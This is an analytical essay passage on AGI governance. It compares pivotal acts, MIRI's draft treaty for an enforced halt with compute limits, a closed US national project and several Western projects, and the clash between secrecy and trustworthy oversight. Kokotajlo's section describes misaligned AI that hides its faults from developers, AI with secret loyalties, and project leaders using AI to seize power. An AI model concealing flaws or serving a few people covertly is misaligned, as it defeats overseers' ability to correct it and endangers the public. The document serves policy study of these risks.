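Rob Bensinger objected more generally that each extra institution adds a point of failure and makes flaws harder to spot. He was willing to choose a process if it proved the best option, but he expected to need something more like a single act. He also pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful project that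 waits for many governments to agree may do no damage itself and still leave time for a careless project to destroy the world.

Bensinger supported slowing the whole field before anyone had AGI. He expected that once somebody had it, another AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. Delay only postpones this deadline unless it gives people time to remove the danger.

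He also objected to treating advocates of pivotal acts as villains. He argued that even someone who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need such an act should want people to have thought it through, because a rushed plan would be worse. Another participant guessed that acts planned in this way had a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds and proposed that both sides encourage public discussion of the two approaches.

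Bensinger's request is reasonable and mostly compatible with Critch's warning. Researchers can discuss a forcible shutdown without working for an institution that intends one. Such discussion is awkward for researchers who want to influence AI companies or governments, since, as one commenter noted, openly advocating a pivotal act makes people there less likely to trust them.

The most useful suggestion in the discussion was to argue about specific outcomes. The standard pivotal act has a clear outcome, in which nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI. The commenter who made the suggestion knew of no process with an equally concrete result, but MIRI published one three years later.

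### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI had long put more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, which faced obvious difficulties. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explains why this changed. MIRI had lost much of its remaining hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Nate Soares had already written in 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

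Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. One staff member disagreed, expecting that persuading AI lab leaders and building a scientific consensus would achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

MIRI's later statements are more definite. Its *April 2024 newsletter* describes the goal as agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published the next month, Duleba (2024) wrote that only a worldwide shutdown would prevent a catastrophe. Since governments were not ready for that, MIRI also proposed an "off switch", the laws and technical means that would let them impose a halt later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared this approach with a US national project that races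 to gain control over AI development worldwide. They rated the national project's risks of war, loss of control over AI and harmful permanent rule as high. For an off switch followed by a halt, they rated the risks of war and loss of control as low and the risk of harmful permanent rule as medium.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer Yudkowsky's 2021 question about what a two-year delay would be for. According to Bourgon's update, both think people should not try to align smarter-than-human AI at their current level of intelligence. A long halt would give humanity time to enhance its intelligence, for instance by uploading minds, and the enhanced people could then work on alignment.

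### How an enforced halt would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the treaty, the United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that recruits other countries and suppresses dangerous projects in those that refuse.

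The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with 10²² to 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the proposed maximum. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total, would have to move to a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Someone trying to evade the limit with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

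This margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold every year. An H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so 16 H100s match about 50 to 160 of them. If the trend continued, one home computer could do the cluster's work after four or five years. A single invention can also remove much of the margin. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Without these restrictions, Bensinger would be right to worry about delay, and the halt would fail on a fairly predictable date.

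If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that states using force would have to state their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the dangerous work had ended. The draft answers the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch in 2022 fairly directly, because it names who would do the monitoring and who would use force. It is also about as frightening as he said an honest proposal would be.

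### What remains of the closed project

A long lead is no longer necessary under the treaty, and the United States would give up the one it has. Nobody has to align an AGI before stopping a violator either, which removes the longest delay from MIRI's earlier plan. But the coalition faces a time limit of its own. Let B be the time a cheating country needs to reach superintelligence after its first banned step, D the time others take to detect the violation, and R the time they take to stop it. The halt holds only if

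D + R < B

Suppose a cheater needs 12 months to finish and the others take five months to notice, which leaves them less than seven months to respond. If a secret discovery lets the cheater finish in four months, they find out a month too late. Scher and colleagues recognize that existing chips shorten the time a cheater needs. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspectors to detect cheating quickly.

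These proposals keep some secrecy but change its purpose. The draft cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone thought of it. Countries could not share prohibited research, and the details of tests on new models would be secret by default. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* proposes confining all advanced AI work to a few monitored and secured locations. They would be closed to the public and secured against thieves, as in the 2017 plan, but open to a rival state's inspectors. Any training run in the monitored range would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Yudkowsky's closed project hid its work from everyone who might stop it, but under these proposals, hiding it from the inspectors would be illegal. Inspection might leak dangerous ideas, a risk that Scher and colleagues accept.

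Under the draft, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent. Because neither government could run the system alone, each would have to trust the other less than MIRI's plan required the world to trust one project's leaders. The unanimity rule does not help if both governments want the same bad thing, such as using the monitoring to control their own citizens. The authors admit that the draft creates openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the present course worse because between one and ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence.

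A single project might still return eventually. The possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. Such a project would be close to the global Manhattan Project that Yudkowsky called unrealistic in 2017, except that the race would already be over.

Scher and colleagues concede that if the halt starts to fail, leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of building it themselves. The original argument for acting first would then return earlier than planned, though the government would probably have fewer rivals and a better understanding of alignment.

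### What governments did in 2026

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. The May 2026 summary proposes starting with simple promises and shared information, then jointly testing verification, and finally agreeing to binding limits. Observers can therefore judge the year's talks against the earlier steps instead of the finished treaty.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first visit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found only uncertain promise in the new channels for dialogue. In September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments nevertheless agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and a channel for AI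 incidents. The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not imply a focus on superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

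According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

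| Step on MIRI's path | Reported result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure | A promise on another subject, human involvement in military decisions |
| Each country tracks its own chips and AI research | None |
| Secure channels between senior officials | An incident channel, with no public rules for its use |
| Regular disclosure of AI capabilities and advance notice of large training runs | None |
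| Joint tests of verification and binding limits on training | None |

The channel is a step forward and could help in a crisis, for instance if one country mistook the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But nothing in the table would stop or slow a project building superintelligence. The military promise concerns how countries use AI, so a country could keep it while training a system that nobody can control, and the promise would not bind that system.

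US and Chinese chip policies work against a treaty. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. MIRI's draft treaty also uses export controls, but mainly against countries outside the agreement, while members open their own chips to inspection. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have another supply chain to monitor. Bessent also wanted US laboratories to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, but the treaty would require the United States to give up that lead.

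All this supports Yudkowsky's doubt that measures strong enough to work would be politically acceptable, but it doesn't prove him right, because governments sometimes change course quickly after a disaster or near miss. MIRI is counting on something like that. But its draft is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research, and MIRI warned that the draft might no longer be sufficient if governments waited. METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by the fall of 2026. Trump and Xi were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

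## The case for one national project without a pivotal act

MIRI's draft treaty would require the United States to give up its lead over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the country to extend that lead and put a single closed project in charge of it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became widely known in June 2024 when he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page online essay (Fortune, 2025). He asks for much of what Yudkowsky asked for in 2017, including tight security, a long lead and a sound chain of command. But he argues from national security, so his case is a good test of whether those demands can be justified without a pivotal act.

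### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" rather than be seized outright. They might form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like Boeing's to the Defense Department. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

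His first reason is rivalry with China. He expects superintelligence to make existing armed forces obsolete within years, and compares this to the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If AI squeezes decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such a lead to dominate other countries and to make its rule at home permanent, because robot soldiers and police don't rebel. In 2024 he thought China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American methods.

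The second reason is theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave, and guards for the data centers. He thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. MIRI's 2017 standards include many of these measures, but Yudkowsky mainly feared careless use of stolen code, while Aschenbrenner worries more about which governments would get the weapon.

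His third reason is that a lead gives the project time for safety work. In the chapter on China, Situational Awareness contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead, which would leave "no margin at all for safety". The project might have to pause for six months while AI was rapidly improving AI, or move much of its computing power to alignment. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead and nearly all of the average American lead over China, which is seven months. A project with a two-month lead would end the pause four months behind.

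A merger would make it easier to pause even if it didn't speed up research. The leading American companies are so close together that none could pause alone for six months without falling behind the others. A merged project could fall behind only China and other outsiders. But the lead Aschenbrenner calls "healthy" is two years, the same as MIRI's, and merging companies that are all about seven months ahead of China would not create a two-year lead.

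### How the preventive step returns

None of these reasons involves stopping other projects. The first would hold even if Chinese AI were perfectly aligned, since a dictator would want an obedient superintelligence. To this extent, someone can want a closed project with a long lead without believing in pivotal acts.

But Aschenbrenner also wants the winner to control who else may build superintelligence. He expects new technology to make weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for North Korea or a terrorist group to threaten everyone. The American project would therefore strengthen defenses, shut down rogue superintelligences that escape from other people's careless projects, and enforce a nonproliferation regime. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for giving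 up their own superintelligence projects. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which was backed by American military power and offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb.

For a country that refuses the deal, this is close to a pivotal act in the narrow sense. Unlike in Yudkowsky's version, a government and its allies would carry it out, and they would bargain before using force. Aschenbrenner also has more hope for defense, since he wants superintelligence to "stabilize the offense/defense balance" in biology. He thinks rivals who are about to lose might attempt military sabotage, and he hopes the deal would prevent it. Hendrycks and his colleagues would expect the sabotage to begin much earlier, before anyone had won or offered a deal.

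He thinks an early safety treaty like MIRI's is unrealistic. If a few months' lead is decisive, each side can gain everything by cheating, and each fears that the other will cheat first. Cold War arms control was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so hiding a few more made little difference. If neither side had any, a small secret arsenal would be enormously powerful. This is a serious objection to an AI treaty, but it also applies to his own regime, which could survive cheating only if the American lead were so large that a cheater could be stopped before catching up. His plan thus relies on a decisive strategic advantage, just as Yudkowsky's does. Although it explains how the United States wins the race, it doesn't explain how the world stays safe after the lead runs out unless it includes some control over other builders.

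### What the US government has done

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, proposed something similar. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members voted to approve the report. It called for long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX" rating, which would put orders for AI equipment ahead of other orders under the rules for defense production.

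Neither measure would merge the companies, keep their research secret or give them time for alignment. The commission wanted funding and urgency like the Manhattan Project's, but its program could have left several American projects racing one another as well as China. Axios (2025) noted that the proposal came when both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.

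U.S. officials have since adopted the Manhattan Project name more readily than the program. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials also likened to the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, and 342 institutions take part. The mission is thus a large research program built around AI and bears little resemblance to a closed project that builds AGI.

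The government has also moved closer to the AI companies without combining them. In June 2026 Trump was exploring government stakes in them, though the title of Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) suggests the aim was to share the wealth. In October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's dealings with the companies and others. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no budget or statutory authority. One of the four, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had signed a one-page safety accord with Trump that set no deadlines or penalties. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign.

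One congressional proposal even favors a more open approach. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American businesses were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, partly because the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. The report's first group of recommendations is about building one. An American open-weight model might reduce China's influence, but anyone in the world could download it, which a closed project is meant to prevent.

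Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but the political ones mostly had not. There had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no organized coalition of democracies. Export controls had loosened, though the Commerce Department tightened them again in November. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, and he expected the government to act late and suddenly, as it did with COVID-19 in March 2020. So the record does not refute him, but by late 2026 the United States had no national AGI project of the kind he describes.

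### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project is inevitable. The research organization Forethought disagrees, and doubts that merging the Western AGI projects would be an improvement. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) considers how racing, concentration of power and information security would change if only one organization in the West, which mostly means the United States, did pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The paper describes itself as a rough research note.

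With one Western project, no company would have to cut corners on safety to keep up with another. But competition can also make developers safer. Companies have reason to examine one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation might slow the race without a merger, and teams inside one large project could still compete. Forethought therefore expects a single project to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much.

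The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the computers could speed up American research and lengthen the lead, which would give the project more time to pause later. Several things could cancel this out:

- China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently, so the American lead might not grow at all.
- A single project might be slowed by bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas. One commenter on the note thought fusion research had slowed to a crawl after it centralized, though another blamed the materials available at the time.
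- China might try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where companies make most of the advanced chips.
- Leaders who had sold the project to the public as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

The last point is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly to give the project time for safety work. Forethought's best guess is that the race with China would get worse.

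Forethought is more confident that centralizing would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western competitor would have the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also be closer to the government, because there is only one president to deal with, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other. All this would make a coup easier. Forethought worries particularly about secret loyalties, where an AI covertly serves a few people, because fewer outsiders would be able to find them.

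Good design could limit this effect. For example, the project might do only pre-training and safety tests, and let many private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But Forethought points out that such limits are policy choices, which a government can reverse, while a company with competitors must sell good products to survive.

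Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence would be more dangerous than government control. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government without the staff's help, he argues, since AI would have replaced most of them. He adds that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, and that nobody tries to restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons by giving companies their own. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

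He is right that nobody should want a chief executive to have such power, but a government can have authority over several AI companies without merging them. His argument also depends on people who can refuse orders, yet he describes China under superintelligence as having robot soldiers that always obey. An American president could have the same soldiers. The nuclear comparison isn't reassuring either, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, as Gibbons notes. A closed project would make the problem worse by hiding its work from outsiders who might object.

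A merger would leave thieves with fewer systems to attack, and the merged project would have more money and more help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might come earlier, before its defenses were ready. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop minor states and criminals than to stop China. It also thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several separate companies.

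A commenter gave an example that favors a merger. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, it has to divide its effort, which lowers its chance against each to about 33 percent. If the attempts are independent, its chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. To be as safe overall as the single project, each of the three would have to lower the agency's chance to about 21 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that each of several projects needs better security to reach the same overall safety. But *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by China already. If that's true, a merger that doesn't screen its staff would bring the spies into one place.

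Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good, and that it is probably harmful because it concentrates power. Forethought says it could easily be wrong, for instance if only a single project can be made secure, or if regulators can't restrain competing companies. It also puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Its conclusion depends heavily on this estimate, because concentrated power is dangerous only if some person controls the AI. Yudkowsky thinks the most likely outcome is that nobody controls it, so he could accept everything Forethought says about power and still prefer one project.

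They also disagree with him about what a leader should be able to do. A pivotal act requires a leader strong enough to overrule everyone else. To keep the leading project from gaining such a decisive strategic advantage, Forethought suggests making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The project might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

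### Draws from an urn

The best reply to Forethought came from a commenter who compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AGIs and others are misaligned, and nobody can be sure which kind will come next. The commenter argued that a misaligned AGI does more harm than an aligned one does good, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. An aligned AGI therefore does not help much if another project draws a misaligned one three months later. The commenter concluded that people should draw as rarely as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any aligned AGI to improve the odds before drawing again.

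This argument differs from the one about racing because more projects would mean more chances of a misaligned AGI even if no developer hurried. The risk grows with the number of projects, as it does with the number of independent reckless actors. If each of three projects independently has a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned AGI, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent.

One of the note's authors replied that a good project might save the others. A laboratory that solved alignment could share the method, or win customers by proving that its AI was safe. It could also produce evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, which would make every developer more careful. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The commenter later added that several companies had since released models that blatantly lied, and that people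 used them anyway because they were so capable. The author accepted this as modest evidence against relying on customers, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

The urn argument has two weaknesses as a case for merging. First, it assumes that the merged project's draw is no worse than the others. In the example with three projects, the single one is safer only if its own risk stays below 14 percent, and another commenter feared that a national project started soon would have a leader who didn't take the danger seriously. Second, it supports having fewer draws, not necessarily a single project. A public body that had to approve every major training run could limit draws while several companies continued to exist, and Forethought suggests something like this. The commenter would call such strict regulation centralization too, but it would concentrate power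 less than a single developer.

The argument doesn't require the merged project to stop anyone abroad. Merging three American companies into one leaves two fewer projects that could go wrong, but the foreign projects still could. Suppose the three American projects each have a 5 percent risk, two less careful foreign ones each have a 20 percent risk, and the risks are independent. If the merged project also has a 5 percent risk, the merger lowers the total risk from about 45 percent to 39 percent. Even if the merged project were perfectly safe, the foreign projects would leave a risk of 36 percent.

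To reduce that remainder, somebody would have to make the foreign projects safer or stop them, by treaty, by a deal like Aschenbrenner's, or by force. The commenter's own examples of defenses that would work are similar measures, including destroying advanced computing hardware, controlling who may use it, and agreeing to a worldwide treaty against advanced AI.

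## The conflict between secrecy and trustworthy command

A project that means to stop foreign rivals by force has to keep them from obtaining its system before it is ready. Yudkowsky's plan also needs commanders whom other people can trust with the result. Critics of closed projects argue that these demands conflict, because a project that shuts out spies also shuts out most of the people who could check whether its leaders are careful and honest. The severity of the conflict depends partly on how much secrecy the project needs, and for how long.

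### How long the secret has to last

The project in the earlier example needed 15 months to align its AGI and carry out the act. Call a leak fatal if it gives a working copy of the system, or enough to build one quickly, to somebody who would run it. If the chance of a fatal leak is m in every month, and the months are independent, the secret survives T months with probability

(1 − m)^T

If the monthly chance of a leak, m, is 2 percent, the secret has about a 74 percent chance of lasting 15 months. If m is 10 percent, that chance falls to about 21 percent. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured m. The table adds the shortest and longest leads from Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, for an act that takes three months.

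| Chance of a fatal leak each month | Secret lasts 9 months | 15 months | 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 96 percent | 93 percent | 87 percent |
| 2 percent | 83 percent | 74 percent | 58 percent |
| 10 percent | 39 percent | 21 percent | 6 percent |

To have a 90 percent chance of lasting 15 months, a project must keep its monthly risk at or below about 0.7 percent. Suppose all of that risk comes from 150 employees, the number Yudkowsky used when he worried about loose talk over a beer. Each employee could then have at most about a 1 in 1,400 chance of causing a fatal leak over the whole period, and the simplest way to meet that standard is to tell fewer people.

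Assuming that the months are independent favors the project. A spy who already works there can copy the system as soon as it exists, rather than having a small new chance each month. If *America's Superintelligence Project* is right that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, the table is too optimistic for any project that starts with those laboratories' current staff.

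### What has leaked so far

In the best-documented theft, the former Google software engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

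On September 30, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to Tucker (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. The company used its own models to trace the device and concluded that one of its engineers had planted it a few days earlier. It said it had evidence that he planned to hide more around the building. Prosecutors charged the engineer, a Saudi national, with trying to intercept conversations. A court later ordered him detained, and The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited his contacts with a Saudi royal. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

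OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had taken model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in that room could have picked up what executives said about the company's technology, and no protection for the weights would have prevented that. Yudkowsky feared leaked ideas as well as leaked code. It is encouraging that the device was discovered quickly, but the suspect was an employee, and the room had no security camera when the device was placed there.

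Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, without a break-in. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of Claude, GPT and Gemini on an industrial scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge.

As far as the public record shows, none of these cases involved the theft of a leading model's weights. That is weak reassurance, because the public hears only about spies who get caught, and a good intelligence service would try to leave no trace. The companies are evidently worried. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. It quotes the head of Strider, a company that studies state espionage, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in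 the same way" as countries.

Nobody has shown that a private laboratory can keep out a state that makes theft its top priority. Most of the measures that Aschenbrenner and MIRI proposed to prevent such theft, such as close monitoring of staff, would work equally well against an honest employee who wanted to warn the public. A system that flags unusual downloads, for instance, would flag an engineer copying files whether they were meant for a foreign government or a congressional committee.

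### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity, for much the same reasons as MIRI. He expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he explained why he had changed his mind.

He thinks secrecy will be the default. He guessed that companies were then announcing new frontier capabilities three to nine months after they first existed. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would hide their system for longer because they would fear competitors, a public backlash and being shut down. Automation makes secrecy easier, since fewer people need to know about a project whose AI does the research. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were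 aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss.

Kokotajlo expects this arrangement to fail at detecting misalignment. Some faults in an AI do no harm if they are discovered late, because the AI doesn't conceal them. Others lead the AI to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them, and even one of these could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its overseers and with access to everything. He thinks hurried, mostly automated development would probably produce a few such faults. The people in charge would also have reasons not to look very hard. In one of his examples, the project could retrain its system so that people could monitor its high-level thoughts, but this would take a lot of time and money and make the system weaker. Someone would then argue against retraining on the grounds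 that the system probably wasn't thinking anything terrible.

Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. The physicists could start from known laws of nature, whereas nobody has laws that predict which goals a large neural network will acquire in training, and researchers can't reliably measure those goals afterward.

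If the AI turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have enormous power. They could tell it to help them take over the US government and later the world. Kokotajlo also describes people who never planned a coup. They might worry that if they gave up power, they would be put on trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, so they would ask their AI how to avoid that.

He also doesn't think telling the president would help much. Project leaders with bad intentions would want to bring the White House in early, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who had known for months would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the project's safety claims, and every outside expert would be another possible leak.

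Kokotajlo, however, thinks secrecy would achieve very little. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He notes that Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. He expects the Chinese government to find out what an American AGI project is doing whether or not the American public knows, and rivals to race about as hard as they can either way.

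The comparison with the bomb is good but incomplete. Soviet spies learned a great deal, yet the Soviet Union still needed four years after the first American test to build and explode its own bomb. A spy who copies an AGI's weights has the weapon immediately. Smaller competitors and developers of open models also lack spies as good as the Soviet Union's, so publishing something Beijing already knew might help them considerably. Kokotajlo's point that secrecy fails against rivals is therefore strongest for states and for an AGI's existence and abilities, and weaker for the methods behind it.

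### More reviewers without more thieves

Kokotajlo's proposal takes account of this difference. Companies would keep their weights private, but the public would know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists would study them and criticize each company's safety case, its written argument that it isn't endangering anyone. Companies would publish how their best internal models perform on important tests. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, and employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. The same small group would still make the decisions, but Kokotajlo estimates that ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would go into checking the systems.

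To estimate roughly what is at stake in choosing reviewers, suppose an AI has a fatal flaw. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 20 percent chance of finding it and a 0.1 percent chance per month of causing a fatal leak.

- Ten reviewers have an 89 percent chance of finding the flaw, and the secret has an 86 percent chance of lasting 15 months. The chance that both go well is about 77 percent.
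- Thirty reviewers would almost certainly find the flaw, but the secret would have only a 64 percent chance of lasting.

With these numbers, about a dozen reviewers would be best, which favors a closed project, but that result depends on giving every reviewer access to something worth stealing. If reviewers can question the model but never touch its weights or code, their chance of causing a fatal leak might be a hundred times lower. The secret would then have a 98.5 percent chance of lasting with a hundred reviewers. With ten thousand, the chance would still fall to 22 percent, so Kokotajlo's full proposal requires that questioning a model almost never lets anyone copy it. The American accusations about industrial-scale copying are a reason to doubt this, although a company can watch known researchers more closely than millions of anonymous customers.

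Yudkowsky would probably object to the 20 percent. He thinks very few people have the skill to see what is wrong with an alignment plan, so most additional reviewers would have almost no chance of spotting a flaw and would only add risk. If he is right, the project needs skilled outside reviewers rather than a large number of them. But the project can't find out whether he is right by asking its own reviewers, because they could be the kind of small, confident and mistaken group that Kokotajlo worries about.

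### What Anthropic's redactions left out

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's 2026 assessment to avoid helping competitors, which is a small real example of this conflict. Their agreement allowed METR to say publicly that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust both METR's honesty and its judgment on questions where experts could reasonably disagree.

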